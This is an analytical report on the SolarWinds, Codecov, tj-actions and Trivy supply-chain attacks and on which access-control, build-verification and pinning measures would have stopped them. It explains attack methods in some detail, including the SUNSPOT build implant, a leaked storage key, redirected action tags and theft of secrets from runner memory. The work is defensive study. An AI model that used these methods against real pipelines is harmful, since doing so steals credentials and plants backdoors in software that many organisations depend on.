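The checks in the third step guarded against a failed build, which would have prompted SolarWinds' developers to investigate. If a developer had edited the file since the intruders prepared their version, SUNSPOT left it alone. The replacement also switched off compiler warnings around the added lines, so that nothing odd appeared in the build logs. The operators could also signal SUNSPOT to finish any tampering in progress and then quit. Killing it halfway might have left a broken source file.

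The investigators had trouble finding the tampering. KPMG, a consulting firm that worked for SolarWinds, describes in *Working together to mitigate the threat of future malware attacks* a search that began in the source repository, where two years of history showed no malicious change. The server running TeamCity, the program that coordinated the builds, also looked normal. The tampering had happened later in the build, on a machine that compiled the code. According to TechTarget's *SolarWinds response team recounts early days of attack*, the breakthrough came when a developer noticed a powered-off virtual machine that still held the bad compiled code.

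The repository never contained the backdoor, so reviewing the source would not have exposed it. Checking the signature would not have helped customers either, because SolarWinds had signed the altered product with its valid certificate.

### Who received the backdoor and who was exploited

Ramakrishna told NPR that about 18,000 customers may have downloaded the altered update between March and June 2020. He thought the intruders then compromised about 100 companies and about a dozen government agencies. That is roughly 0.6 per cent of the 18,000. The company gave both estimates while the investigation was still under way.

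The intruders seem never to have used the backdoor against most customers who received the update, for several reasons. A customer had to install the update as well as download it, and the Orion server needed an internet connection. SUNBURST then lay dormant for up to two weeks before it looked up a web address that contained the victim's network name in encoded form. The intruders could use these lookups to identify the network and decide whether it interested them. FireEye found that some replies made the backdoor shut itself down permanently. In December 2020, however, customers could hardly know that their backdoor had gone unused.

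The compromise of SolarWinds' pipeline harmed all 18,000 customers, but the later break-ins at the 112 also depended partly on those customers' own networks. Orion often has administrative rights over the systems it monitors, which Ramakrishna suggested as a possible reason the intruders chose it. Keeping an Orion server off the open internet would have cut the backdoor off from its operators, and limiting Orion's rights would have left the intruders with less access to start from. Narrower access on the customers' side could therefore have prevented or reduced the later break-ins, even without changes to the pipeline.

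### What narrower rights would have changed

The intruders inserted the backdoor using write access to the folder from which MsBuild read Orion's source. The pipeline needed much the same access, because it had to copy the source onto the machine before compiling it. It also needed to deliver a finished product for release.

Narrower access to the artifact store would not have stopped the attackers from inserting the backdoor. If the release job had been allowed to add new versions of Orion but not overwrite or delete old ones, it would still have finished normally and added a version with the backdoor. If the store had also required a second person's approval, that person would have seen a release built from reviewed source on the expected machine.

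A security researcher, Vinoth Kumar, told NPR that he had found the password for a SolarWinds download server online, and that it was "solarwinds123". Tighter write access to that server would have been well worth having. But SolarWinds says the password had nothing to do with the attack on Orion, and the forensic evidence fits this, since someone who can replace a finished file has little reason to interfere with a compiler.

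The effect of tighter control over the build machine is harder to judge. Windows normally allows only administrators to use the memory-reading privilege SUNSPOT relied on or to schedule a program to start at boot. So SUNSPOT very probably ran with administrator rights, which a compile job rarely needs. But removing those rights from the job's account might not have been enough. An intruder who controlled that account could still have written to the source folder and could probably have inspected a copy of MsBuild running under the same account. Keeping SUNSPOT running after a reboot would have been more difficult.

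If the intruders instead came in through an employee's administrator account, the build job's own rights hardly mattered. Narrower access would have prevented the insertion by this route if the employee didn't need to administer the build machine, but it would have made no difference if the employee's job was to maintain build machines. NSA and CISA's advice to keep developers from changing the build environment would have helped only in the first case.

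The public record doesn't show which case is true, because SolarWinds has not published whose credentials led to the build server or what rights they carried. The company may not know everything itself, since it says the intruders altered and disabled logs. A law firm also ran the investigation, which generally protects the findings from disclosure in court, as NPR explains.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged in a lawsuit that SolarWinds was "freely granting administrative rights to employees" between 2017 and 2020, according to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds*. The allegation was about employees in general, not the build server. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the case but let the claims about access controls proceed, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims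 Against SolarWinds* (2024) reports. At that stage a judge takes the allegations as true without testing them, and the SEC dropped the case in November 2025.

Replacing the build machine often would have reduced the harm whichever account the intruders used. SUNSPOT depended on a machine that stayed in place between builds. If each machine had been destroyed after one build, SUNSPOT would have been destroyed with it, and the intruders would have had to reinstall it before each release. They might also have altered the template used to create the machines, which would have put SUNSPOT on all of them, so the template needs at least as much protection as the machines.

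### Signing a tampered build

A software signature proves that somebody with access to the signing key signed exactly these bytes. Orion's signature was genuine in this sense, but it could not prove that the signed product matched the source code its developers had written. Customers tend to assume that a signature proves this too.

SolarWinds has not said publicly whether the build machine could use the signing key directly or whether anybody approved each signature. If the machine could use the key directly, moving the key to a separate signing service would have prevented the intruders from stealing it, but SolarWinds would still have signed the backdoor for them. Moving an upload credential to a separate job has the same limit. Requiring a person to approve the signature would probably have failed too, because the approver would have seen clean source and a successful build.

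A better safeguard is a signing service that signs a product only when there is independent evidence that it came from the approved source. To get that evidence, somebody has to compile the same source again on another system and compare the results, because compiled code looks nothing like its source and can't be compared with it directly.

### Reproducible builds and independent rebuilds

The comparison is easiest if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same inputs always produce a bit-for-bit identical file. Many builds are not. SolarWinds' *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022) gives the example of a build that writes the current time into its output. Building the same source again two minutes later produces a file with a different hash, and nobody can tell from the hashes alone whether the difference is harmless. Developers can often fix this by removing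 the timestamps.

Reproducibility by itself would not have exposed SUNSPOT. The implant inserted the same replacement file each time, so a reproducible build on the compromised server would have produced the same backdoored Orion however often SolarWinds repeated it. The protection comes from repeating the build on a system that the intruder doesn't control, which the industry specification SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) calls a "verified reproducible" build. If the two results differ, something has gone wrong on at least one system. Matching results mean that either both systems compiled the source faithfully or the same alteration occurred on both.

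How much a match proves depends on how independent the systems are. Suppose an intruder has a 1 in 50 chance of getting into each of two build systems. If the two break-ins are independent, the chance of getting into both is

1/50 × 1/50 = 1/2,500.

If one administrator's password opens both systems, the risk goes back up to 1 in 50, and the second system adds almost no protection. SLSA similarly warns that a single flaw in pipeline software may compromise all the rebuilders that run it.

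Comparing builds also does not detect malicious inputs. If the intruders had committed SUNBURST to Orion's repository, both systems would have compiled it and the results would have matched. The results would also match if both systems downloaded the same malicious library. The comparison does not detect later changes to the product either, unless customers check that they received the file that passed.

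Anyone can rebuild an open-source program, but outsiders can't rebuild a commercial one like Orion without its source. A vendor therefore has to share its source or run several independent build systems of its own. The second option is probably too expensive for most vendors, according to SLSA, and customers would still have to take the vendor's word that the results matched.

### Provenance records and the SLSA levels

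Provenance records take less work because they don't require a second build. SLSA grades them by how hard they are to falsify. The requirements below come from SLSA's *Build*, which sets out the levels, and the last column follows from them.

| Level | What it requires | What it guards against | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing | – |
| 1 | A provenance record, possibly unsigned | Mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit | Nobody forges the record |
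| 2 | A hosted build platform that creates and signs the record | Changes to the product after the build | Nobody interferes with the build itself |
| 3 | A platform that isolates builds from each other and keeps the signing key away from the build's steps | Tampering during the build, for example by another job | Nobody has compromised the platform or its administrators |

At levels 1 and 2, a provenance record for the backdoored Orion would have looked normal, since it would have named the right source and build system. Level 3 comes closer to the problem. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, a working draft, describes a malicious build that waits on a shared machine for another build to start, then swaps its source files. The second build's provenance record still lists the clean files. This is very nearly what SUNSPOT did, and the draft's remedy is to run each build in its own virtual machine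 or something similar. But SUNSPOT seems to have had administrator rights on the machine, rather than those of an ordinary build job, and isolating builds from one another doesn't stop someone who administers the machine they run on.

SLSA lists SolarWinds under a statement that many recent attacks "could have been prevented" by its framework. The SolarWinds entry claims only that higher levels make it harder to forge provenance and gain persistence. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but the intruders would not have had to forge anything, because the platform would have signed a misleading record without their help.

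The draft proposes a separate set of levels for the build environment to address compromised administrators. The platform would have to prove that a build machine started from the expected template with remote access disabled. At the highest level, the build would run in memory that the hardware protects even from the host machine's administrators. The current specification, version 1.2, includes none of this.

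SLSA also argues for preferring provenance to access control. It says access rules are "almost impossible to get right and keep right" because people keep getting access they shouldn't have, so users should demand proof for each artifact. This is persuasive when an intruder uploads a file without going through the pipeline, because the file will lack a valid provenance record. It is less persuasive for SolarWinds, where the compromised system would have produced the proof, and malicious TanStack packages have since carried valid provenance. Provenance therefore still depends on good access control on the platform that signs it.

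### SolarWinds' redesigned build process

SolarWinds says it changed its process in three phases. The first took effect with an Orion release on 25 January 2021. The company began to build the product twice, trace the compiled files back to hashes of their source files, and compare those hashes with the files in its repository. This check targets SUNSPOT's method, because the hash of a swapped file would not match. In the second phase, completed in July 2021, SolarWinds recreated its build environment on AWS. The third was an entirely new build system, and its first products came in July and October 2021.

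SolarWinds' new build system creates machines for a single task and then destroys them. It has three environments. Developers use the standard one. The validation environment repeats the build without an internet connection and receives its work through a message queue. The third runs security checks. The standard and validation environments sign a record of every step and store it in a shared database, where staff can check whether a commit produced the same artifacts in both.

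SolarWinds considered CircleCI and GitHub Actions for this and rejected them. It explains that in both, developers define everything a build does in files they can edit, so a malicious insider could remove the security checks. The company has more than 500 engineers and didn't want to rely on all of them leaving the checks in place. Its rule is that developers control what they build but have "zero control" over how it is validated and secured. *Secure by Design*, a 2023 SolarWinds information sheet, adds that no single person has access to all three environments and that colleagues must approve changes to the build steps.

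This applies least privilege to the people who run the builds rather than to the artifact store. If the rules hold, an intruder with one employee's credentials might still alter one build, but not the build SolarWinds compares it with.

Some weak points remain. SolarWinds delivers one of its products, Database Performance Analyzer, in a Microsoft installer file that differs every time it is built. SolarWinds therefore compares the Java components inside and records the installer's hash separately, reasoning that those components contain all the code that runs. But a Windows installer can run its own code during installation, so an intruder who altered only the installer might pass the comparison.

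The environments may also be less independent than they look. SolarWinds built them on Tekton, an open-source pipeline framework, partly because it is easy to deploy in several identical copies. A flaw in Tekton could affect every copy, which is the danger SLSA warns about. Keeping the validation environment off the internet makes it harder for an intruder to get in and install an implant, but it would not have stopped one like SUNSPOT once installed, because SUNSPOT worked without outside instructions.

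The company's two documents differ slightly on the central check. In the earlier one, SolarWinds compares the standard environment with the validation environment. In the information sheet, it compares validation with security before a release. The sheet also mentions regular attacks by internal and external testers but gives no results, so there is no public evidence of whether SolarWinds would now catch a planted implant.

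## Codecov: one storage key and the secrets of its customers' pipelines

In early 2021, an intruder overwrote a finished script in the storage of Codecov, a software company, whereas the SolarWinds intruders had altered Orion during its build. Codecov's customers downloaded and ran the script in their build pipelines, and the altered version sent the secrets it found there to an outside server. Both Codecov and its customers had granted too much access. Codecov's leaked storage key let its holder replace the script, and customers' pipelines let a minor reporting tool read some of their most valuable credentials.

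### How the intruder replaced the script

Codecov measures code coverage, the share of a program's source code that its tests run. After testing, a customer's pipeline sends the results to Codecov, and in 2021 many pipelines did this with a script called the Bash Uploader. These pipelines typically downloaded the script from Codecov's website on each run and executed it immediately. Codecov's ready-made components for the pipeline products GitHub Actions, CircleCI and Bitrise relied on the same script.

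Codecov's *Post-Mortem / Root Cause Analysis (April 2021)* (2021) traces the attack to a container image that Codecov published so that customers could run its service on their own machines. A container image is built in layers, and a file deleted in a later layer remains in the earlier one. One intermediate layer held a key to a Google Cloud Storage account, and anyone who downloaded the image could extract the key.

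The storage key was an HMAC key, which a program uses to sign its requests to the storage service. According to Google Cloud, the signature shows that the account behind the key has authorised the request. The intruder could therefore do whatever that account could do, including replacing the Bash Uploader.

Codecov's *Bash Uploader Security Update* (2021) dates the first alteration to 31 January 2021. Codecov counted 108 separate periods between then and 1 April when the malicious version was up. During each one, the script sent out the address of the customer's repository and all the job's environment variables, which often included secrets.

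The intruder tried to make the servers that received the stolen data look legitimate. *Securing the Supply Chain*, an analysis by the security company Rapid7, found that the first server redirected visitors to Codecov's own website. A second server, set up in March, resembled Codecov's infrastructure more closely. Codecov could not determine conclusively who was responsible.

### The checksum that exposed the change

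Codecov also published on GitHub a checksum for the script, the hash that a genuine copy should have. On 1 April a customer found that the hash of a downloaded copy differed from the published one and told Codecov, which repaired the script the same day.

The comparison worked because the script and its checksum were stored in different places. The intruder had a key to the script's storage but apparently could not change the checksum on GitHub. Rapid7 recommends this separation to software suppliers because an attacker then has to break into two systems.

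It still took 60 days for anyone to report a mismatch. Codecov later admitted that its documentation had not made the check visible enough and that some of its own integrations didn't perform it. Altering the script intermittently may also have helped the intruder, because a customer who checked only once could easily have received a clean copy. A pipeline that ran the check every time and stopped on a mismatch would not have executed the altered script.

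Although the key leaked from the image for Codecov's self-hosted version, customers who used that version were mostly unaffected because their pipelines normally fetched the script from their own installations.

### What the exposed key needed to do

Codecov has not explained what the storage account was for or why its key was present during the image build. The account could presumably both create and delete objects, since Google Cloud's *IAM permissions for Cloud Storage* lists both permissions as required for replacing an object.

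Building a container image doesn't normally require either permission over a script on a public website. The build may need to download files and perhaps upload some elsewhere. Google Cloud's *IAM roles for Cloud Storage* shows that an administrator can grant most storage roles for a single bucket, a store of files with its own access rules. If the leaked key had worked only on some other bucket, the intruder could not have used it to change the script.

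Snyk's *Responsible disclosure* (2021), based on an interview with Codecov's chief executive and chief technology officer, describes the script's storage bucket as "private write, public read". That is a sensible setting for a file that everybody downloads, but it didn't protect the script once an attacker had a key with write access.

Write-once storage would have blocked Codecov's own updates as well as the intruder's change, because pipelines fetched the script from one fixed address and Codecov had to replace the file there with each release. Codecov could have stored each version permanently under a separate name, but customers who wanted the latest version would still have depended on whoever could change the pointer to it.

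A separate release identity fits the case better. With one, only the job that published the Bash Uploader could have overwritten it, and the job that built the image would have used another account, or none. The script's replacement therefore counts as *prevented*, even if the leaked key was the release key itself. In that case, the key's rights were not excessive for publishing the script, and the mistake was giving that key to a job that built a public image. With narrower rights, a key could still have leaked through the image, but it would have been of little use for this attack.

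### Environment variables as a shared pool

An environment variable is a named value that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Pipelines use these variables for ordinary settings and very often for secrets, so that a deployment command can get its password without the password being written in the workflow file. Permissions normally can't be set on individual variables, and each command in the job inherits all of them, so a coverage script gets the deployment password too. The intruder could therefore read secrets from the script's environment, without the search of the runner's memory that later attackers carried out.

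A script that uploads a coverage report needs the report, some details of the commit and at most a credential for Codecov. Access to any other secret is excess privilege. Teams tend to grant it for convenience, by defining their variables once for a whole project and having the pipeline pass them to every job.

Aptible's *Codecov Bash Uploader Compromise* (2021) gives an unusually exact list. Aptible, a company that hosts applications, had used the script in two repositories, both for the visible part of web applications. The pipelines' environment held three credentials:

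- a GitHub token for a machine identity that could only read
- a password for uploading container images
- a password for deploying applications

The coverage upload needed none of these credentials. The intruder could have used the upload password to replace Aptible's images and the deployment password to deploy other software. Aptible checked its access records and found that nobody had misused either password. But the intruder had used the GitHub token to download several repositories.

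Aptible replaced all three credentials on 15 April, the day Codecov announced the attack. Nothing in Aptible's account of the attack suggests that the two passwords would have failed before then, so the intruder seems not to have tried them. The GitHub token was narrower because it could not change any code, but it could read several repositories, and a pipeline often needs only the one it is testing.

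### HashiCorp's signing key

The most serious exposure reported by a customer was at HashiCorp, which makes Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud servers and other infrastructure. HashiCorp uses a private key to sign a list of hashes for each release, and customers can check their downloads against the list. *HCSEC-2021-12* (2021), the company's security bulletin, reports that this key was among the environment variables the altered script could have read. The script ran in only a small subset of HashiCorp's pipelines.

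Anyone who holds such a key can sign a list of malicious files, and the customer's check will pass. To get those files to customers, an intruder would also have needed write access to HashiCorp's download site or some way of sending customers to another site. HashiCorp told customers to download only through its official channel.

HashiCorp examined its logs, signatures and storage records and compared its releases with known-good copies. It found no sign of tampering and no evidence that anyone had used the key. This is good evidence that the releases on its site were genuine, but weaker evidence that nobody had used the key, because a thief could sign files on their own computer without leaving a trace at HashiCorp.

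The exposure did not affect the signatures on HashiCorp's macOS and Windows programs or its Linux packages, which HashiCorp signs by other means. Keeping the signing credentials separate limited the damage, but replacing the exposed key was still laborious. HashiCorp revoked it, signed most existing releases again and announced the change on 22 April. Because Terraform automatically verifies the plug-ins it downloads, HashiCorp released updates four days later so that five versions of Terraform would recognise the new key.

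Some older copies of Terraform could not verify new plug-ins until users updated the software, according to HashiCorp's guidance. The company left the old signatures in place for a time so that existing installations would keep working. An outdated copy would presumably also have accepted a malicious plug-in signed with the exposed key. HashiCorp could not disable the key everywhere within minutes, as a company can with a password on its own server, because the signature check ran on customers' machines.

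Measuring test coverage does not require the key that signs releases. If HashiCorp had given the key only to a signing job that ran no outside scripts, the altered uploader could not have read it, so the exposure counts as *prevented*. How much work this would have taken is less clear. HashiCorp would have had to split the job if signing and coverage shared one, but would only have had to move the key if they already ran in separate jobs that used the same variables.

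### What other customers lost

Estimates of the number of victims differ. Investigators said the intruder had entered hundreds of customers' networks, according to Reuters' *Codecov hackers breached hundreds of restricted customer sites* (2021). Confluent, a data software company whose private repositories the intruder read, estimated that more than 1,000 customers were affected. Neither source explains the basis for its figure.

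In the notices that describe an actual intrusion, the intruder mostly copied source code. Rapid7 (2021) had used Codecov's script on one server that built internal tools. The intruder got into a small number of repositories for those tools, which contained further credentials and some data about customers' security alerts. Rapid7 built its products on other servers, without Codecov, and found no sign that the intruder had reached them. Using separate servers seems to have protected the products, but a stolen credential can give an intruder more access than its own permissions allow if it opens a repository that contains other credentials.

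The Japanese marketplace Mercari (2021) lost more personal information. It counted 27,927 exposed records, 27,889 in its first announcement and 38 more after a full investigation. Some of the later records included customers' addresses, dates of birth and messages. Mercari did not identify the credential that led to them, so it is impossible to tell how many a narrower credential would have protected. By contrast, Vlassis, of the software company Atlassian, reported that a few variables may have been exposed but the company had found no misuse.

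Repairing the script did not cancel the credentials already stolen. Codecov repaired it on 1 April but did not tell customers until 15 April, saying that it needed time to obtain accurate information. On 12 April, between those dates, the intruder copied repositories belonging to the insurer Coalition, according to Coalition's *Incident report in response to the recent Codecov breach*. Even on 15 April, Snyk notes, Codecov had no email address for most of its users.

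Coalition's report describes the exposed credential as a read-only token that Codecov used to access Coalition's GitHub account, so the case may not have involved a pipeline variable. Coalition had already stopped using Codecov, and cancelling the token then would have made it useless to the attacker. If Codecov itself held the token, removing secrets from Coalition's test jobs would have made no difference. However, Codecov's own investigation found no other intrusion into its systems, so it is uncertain how the attacker obtained the token.

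For customers' pipelines generally, the theft of deployment and signing credentials counts as *prevented*, because no coverage upload needs them. The theft of source code counts only as *reduced*, because some test jobs need a token to download private libraries, and the altered script could have taken that token from the environment. A token limited to two libraries would have exposed less than one that gave access to every repository in the company.

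Rapid7 also recommends limiting the addresses that a pipeline's machines can contact. This would have stopped the altered script from sending out what it had read, provided the intruder's servers were not among the allowed addresses. A team would need to know every address its builds legitimately use, which can be hard when the builds install software from many places.

### How driftctl kept its secrets apart

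CloudSkiff, the company behind the open-source infrastructure tool driftctl, also used Codecov's Bash Uploader but kept its deployment secrets away from the script. CloudSkiff's *Codecov bash uploader security issue* describes a CircleCI pipeline with separate jobs for building, testing and deploying. CircleCI lets a team put secrets in a named group, called a context, and list the jobs that receive it. CloudSkiff gave its context only to the deployment job and ran the Bash Uploader in the test job.

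The test job ran whenever somebody pushed code, opened a pull request or made a release. The altered script therefore probably ran there at some point during the two months, although CloudSkiff presents no logs to confirm this. If it did, it found none of the deployment secrets in the job's environment variables.

On the customers' side of the attack, the case shows that a real project could still measure coverage and publish releases with narrower access, using a feature that already existed in 2021. It can't show how often such a separation works, because companies that avoid harm have more reason to publish their settings than companies that don't. The project may also have been an easy case, since an open-source tool's tests are less likely to need private libraries. CloudSkiff investigated itself, but its admission that it had never compared the checksum makes its account somewhat more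 believable.

The software company WSO2 limited Codecov's access by repository instead of by job. WSO2's *Codecov supply chain breach* explains that the company used Codecov for certain public repositories and did not connect sensitive private ones to coverage tools. WSO2 replaced its credentials anyway and found no evidence of compromise. Limiting access by repository is simpler than maintaining a separate context for each job, but it doesn't work for a team that wants to measure coverage of its private code.

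### What Codecov changed

Codecov revoked the stolen key and replaced its other production keys. It rebuilt its public images without the intermediate layers and removed the old versions from Docker Hub. It also set up alerts to notify staff of any change to the Bash Uploader, which could have shortened the 60-day attack considerably had they existed earlier. Codecov also made its own integrations verify the script's checksum.

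Codecov then began to replace the script with a new uploader, a compiled program with a signature and a checksum. Customers still have to check both. Codecov's chief executive, Jerrod Engelberg, conceded in an interview with Snyk that some trust between supplier and customer remains.

The changes listed in the post-mortem include an internal tool that records when Codecov created each key and audits its use, because the company had found this information surprisingly hard to get. Without that record, an administrator who wants to narrow a key's permissions has to guess which jobs will stop working. The listed changes do not include narrower permissions for the storage accounts.

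## tj-actions and Trivy: third-party steps that read every secret in the job

Codecov's script ran inside its customers' pipelines and could read secrets it didn't need. Third-party actions on GitHub are in the same position, and attackers exploited this in March 2025 and again in March 2026. The first attack went through tj-actions/changed-files, an action that lists the files changed by a commit or pull request. The second went through the actions that install and run Trivy, an open-source program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In both cases, the attackers took over a popular action after stealing credentials that were more powerful than the pipelines holding them needed.

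### How a redirected tag exposes a job's secrets

A workflow usually calls a third-party action by its name and a version tag, such as v45. Anyone with write access to the action's repository can point that tag at different code. A workflow can instead pin the action to a commit hash, which nobody can redirect because it is calculated from the exact code.

The two attacks worked in much the same way:

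1. The attackers obtained a token with write access to the action's repository.
2. They redirected the existing version tags to malicious code.
3. Workflows that used those tags downloaded the malicious code on their next run, although nobody had edited the workflow files.
4. The code searched the runner's memory for the job's secrets, then printed them in the job's log (tj-actions) or sent them to an outside server (Trivy).

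The fourth step defeats a common precaution. On GitHub, a developer can put a secret in the environment variables of only the step that needs it, which would have kept it from a script like Codecov's. But the program that runs the job keeps the secrets in its own memory so that it can pass them to the steps. On GitHub-hosted Linux runners, any step can get administrator rights without a password, as Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) points out, and with those rights it can read another program's memory. Attackers later used the same technique against TanStack. A developer can therefore reliably keep a secret from an action only by running the action in a different job.

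### From SpotBugs to tj-actions

*GitHub Actions Supply Chain Attack*, an investigation by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, traces the tj-actions attack back to SpotBugs, an open-source tool that finds errors in Java programs. In November 2024, a SpotBugs maintainer added a personal access token to a workflow in sonar-findbugs, one of the project's smaller repositories, after having trouble with part of its pipeline. The workflow used the `pull_request_target` trigger and ran code from outsiders' pull requests. Eight days later, the attackers submitted a pull request that altered a build script. The workflow ran the script, which gave them the token.

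The attackers waited three months before using the token. On 11 March 2025, they used it to invite a throwaway account into the main SpotBugs repository. Two minutes later, that account pushed a branch with a malicious workflow and deleted it within about a second. GitHub had already started the workflow, which collected every secret in the repository. One was the personal access token of another maintainer, who also worked on reviewdog, a project that automates code review comments.

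This second token could write to reviewdog/action-setup, an action that other actions use. The attackers redirected its v1 tag to malicious code for just under two hours that evening. GitHub's audit log does not record redirected tags for organisations on the free plan, so reviewdog's maintainers had little to alert them. A tj-actions/changed-files workflow then ran an action that used reviewdog's, and the malicious code stole the token of the tj-actions bot, a machine identity that could write to changed-files.

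### Coinbase as the first target

Before using the bot's token against every user of changed-files, the attackers prepared a malicious version aimed only at agentkit, an open-source toolkit from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets AI agents carry out transactions. Coinbase had added changed-files to an agentkit workflow on 7 March, four days before the attackers became active again. Unit 42 suggests they had been watching the action's users and waiting for a valuable one. That would explain the three-month gap, but it is only a hypothesis.

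Coinbase's workflow ran the malicious version at 15:10 UTC on 14 March and leaked a token with write access to agentkit. The workflow had every write permission GitHub offers. Its file was called changelog.yml, so it probably dealt with the project's list of changes, a task that seems unlikely to need all those permissions. An outside researcher warned Coinbase, which removed the workflow at 16:37 and later told Unit 42 that the attack had damaged neither agentkit nor any other Coinbase asset.

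Twenty minutes after Coinbase removed the workflow, the attackers redirected all the tags of changed-files. After months of careful concealment, they then printed the stolen secrets in logs where other people would see them, and Unit 42 could not explain why. StepSecurity detected the attack the same day.

### How many repositories lost secrets

More than 23,000 repositories used changed-files, according to Unit 42, but far fewer leaked secrets. A repository could leak secrets in the wider attack only if its workflow ran after the redirection and before about 10:30 UTC the next morning, when the tj-actions repository went offline. Wiz (2025) saw no sign of the code sending secrets to an outside server. The secrets appeared only in the workflow logs, which outsiders can read only if the repository is public.

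The security firm Endor Labs examined 5,416 repositories that referred to the action. Of these, 614 ran it during the attack and 218 printed secrets. Most of the leaked secrets were repository tokens, which expired by the end of the workflow run. The others included credentials for Docker Hub, npm and AWS, which normally stay valid until their owner replaces them. Because repository tokens expire so quickly, most of the 218 were protected, but Coinbase had less protection because the attackers were ready to collect a token from one particular run.

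The exposed secrets had little to do with the action's task. CISA's *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) lists access keys, personal access tokens, npm tokens and private RSA keys. To list changed files, the action needs a copy of the source and, for some pull requests, read permission. It often shares a job with steps that need more access because developers use its list to decide what to test or publish next.

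Splitting the job, as in the earlier style-checking example, would have kept the action from reading the other steps' secrets. The attackers could still have falsified its list of changed files, which might have made a later job skip a test.

### Where narrower access would have broken the tj-actions chain

The table applies the four questions to each link.

| Link | Right the attackers used | Did the task need it? | Narrower grant | What they could still have done | Verdict |
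|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sonar-findbugs workflow | Inviting a member to the main SpotBugs repository | No | A token for sonar-findbugs only | Tamper with sonar-findbugs | Prevented |
| The main SpotBugs repository | Writing to reviewdog | No | A token for SpotBugs only | Tamper with SpotBugs | Prevented |
| reviewdog/action-setup | Redirecting the v1 tag | Yes, to publish updates | None without changing how reviewdog published updates | Everything they did | Unaffected |
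| The tj-actions workflow | Reading the bot's token | Not to check code | A checking job without the token | Falsify the check | Prevented |
| Users' jobs | Reading all the job's secrets | No | A separate job for listing files | Pass on a false list | Prevented |

The SpotBugs maintainer's token in sonar-findbugs was the first link where narrower access would have ended the chain. GitHub already offered personal access tokens limited to chosen repositories. If the maintainer had used one limited to sonar-findbugs, the attackers could have damaged that repository but could not have invited an account into the main one, where the reviewdog maintainer's token was stored. But they had months to spare and might have found another way in.

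The reviewdog link is different because the maintainers of many actions deliberately move a tag like v1 to each compatible new release, so that users get fixes without editing their workflows. A rule against moving v1 would have blocked the maintainers as well as the attackers. Reviewdog could have published only tags that never move, but its users would then have had to edit their workflows to get each new release.

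Most of the 23,000 projects could not control how SpotBugs or reviewdog stored tokens. They could control only their own use of the action, by pinning it or by keeping secrets out of the job that ran it.

### Trivy's first breach and the incomplete rotation

Trivy's pipeline had a similar weakness to the one in sonar-findbugs. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026), an analysis for the security firm Boost Security, dates the first theft to 27 February 2026. A malicious pull request ran code in Trivy's pipeline that read the runner's memory and stole the token of aqua-bot, a machine identity of Aqua Security. Boost Security's scanning tool had identified the vulnerable workflow three months earlier.

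At least 33 workflows across Aqua's open-source organisation used the aqua-bot token. Proulx concludes from the secret's name and the attackers' later actions that the token could write to many repositories. Aqua has not published the token's exact permissions, but a workflow that checks one pull request does not need to publish releases in other repositories.

Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials. The Trivy maintainers' advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (GitHub, 2026), acknowledges that they did not revoke all the old credentials at once. The replacement took a few days, which could have given an intruder time to steal the new credentials. Suppose an intruder holds tokens A and B, and A can be used to obtain the repository's secrets. If the maintainers replace B while A still works, the intruder can use A to steal the new B. Revoking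 A the next day doesn't shut the intruder out, because the new B still works.

The maintainers believe this could have allowed the attackers to stay, but don't claim to have proved it. Proulx, writing the day after the March attack, considered it an open question how the attackers got back in. Proulx had first reported that Aqua never replaced the bot's token, but withdrew this after another researcher noticed that scheduled jobs had failed on 28 February and recovered on 1 March, as they would if someone had replaced the token they used. The key that signs some of Trivy's Linux packages had not changed since 2019.

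Narrower tokens would have made the slow rotation less dangerous. If the surviving credential had worked in only one repository, it could have exposed only that repository's new secrets, though Aqua would still have had to find and revoke it.

### The redirected tags and the malicious release

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of trivy-action, which runs the scanner, and all seven tags of setup-trivy, which installs it. They also started Trivy's own release pipeline, which built and published a malicious version of the scanner, 0.69.4. The trivy-action count comes from the maintainers' advisory and is probably the best available, since the maintainers had access to the repository's records. Proulx gives 75 of 76, and Aqua's post contains both 75 and 76, with the lower figure in a passage based on work by the security firm Socket.

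According to the advisory, the malicious scanner was available for about three hours, setup-trivy for about four and trivy-action for about twelve. Aqua's second attempt to shut the attackers out also failed. On 22 March, they used separately stolen credentials to publish two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, where the versions stayed for about ten hours. The attackers also made some of Aqua's internal repositories public.

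The altered action stole secrets first and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. On self-hosted runners, it also searched more than 50 file locations for passwords and keys. If it could not reach the attackers' server, it tried to create a public repository in the victim's GitHub account and upload the stolen data there. Aqua notes that this fallback required a personal access token and would have failed with an ordinary repository token. A job that held only the narrower repository token was therefore protected from the fallback, but not from the direct upload to the attackers' server.

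Proulx estimates that more than 10,000 workflows referred to trivy-action. As with tj-actions, that figure counts users whether or not they were compromised. A daily.dev summary of StepSecurity's research reports that 45 of 767 public repositories had run a compromised version, and that five of those had directly exposed secrets their owners had added, such as AWS and Docker Hub credentials. The other 40 presumably lost little beyond their repository tokens. Private repositories may well have lost more, because companies are more likely to deploy from them.

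Aqua's commercial products give some evidence that separation helps. The company builds them outside GitHub, with different pipelines, secrets and signing systems, and does not adopt new open-source code until it has reviewed it. Aqua found no indication that the attack affected these products. This is the company's own finding, but it is consistent with the attack's dependence on GitHub credentials.

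### What pinning stops

Pinning would have stopped the redirected tags from reaching a workflow. The maintainers' advisory lists users as unaffected if they had pinned setup-trivy, or a recent enough version of trivy-action, to a safe commit. According to the advisory, trivy-action itself called setup-trivy by a movable tag before 9 April 2025, so a workflow pinned to an older commit got a clean copy of trivy-action, which then fetched the malicious setup-trivy.

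Pinning an action doesn't pin the software that the action downloads. A workflow that told trivy-action to install the latest scanner could have received version 0.69.4 even if its author had pinned the action.

A pin can also point to code that was malicious from the start. GitHub makes commits in a fork reachable through the original repository's address, so a stranger's commit can look official. The attackers prepared a commit that appeared to belong to GitHub's checkout action and carried a well-known developer's name. They then changed Trivy's release workflow to pin checkout to that commit, with a note claiming to correct the pinning, so the change looked like good practice at a glance.

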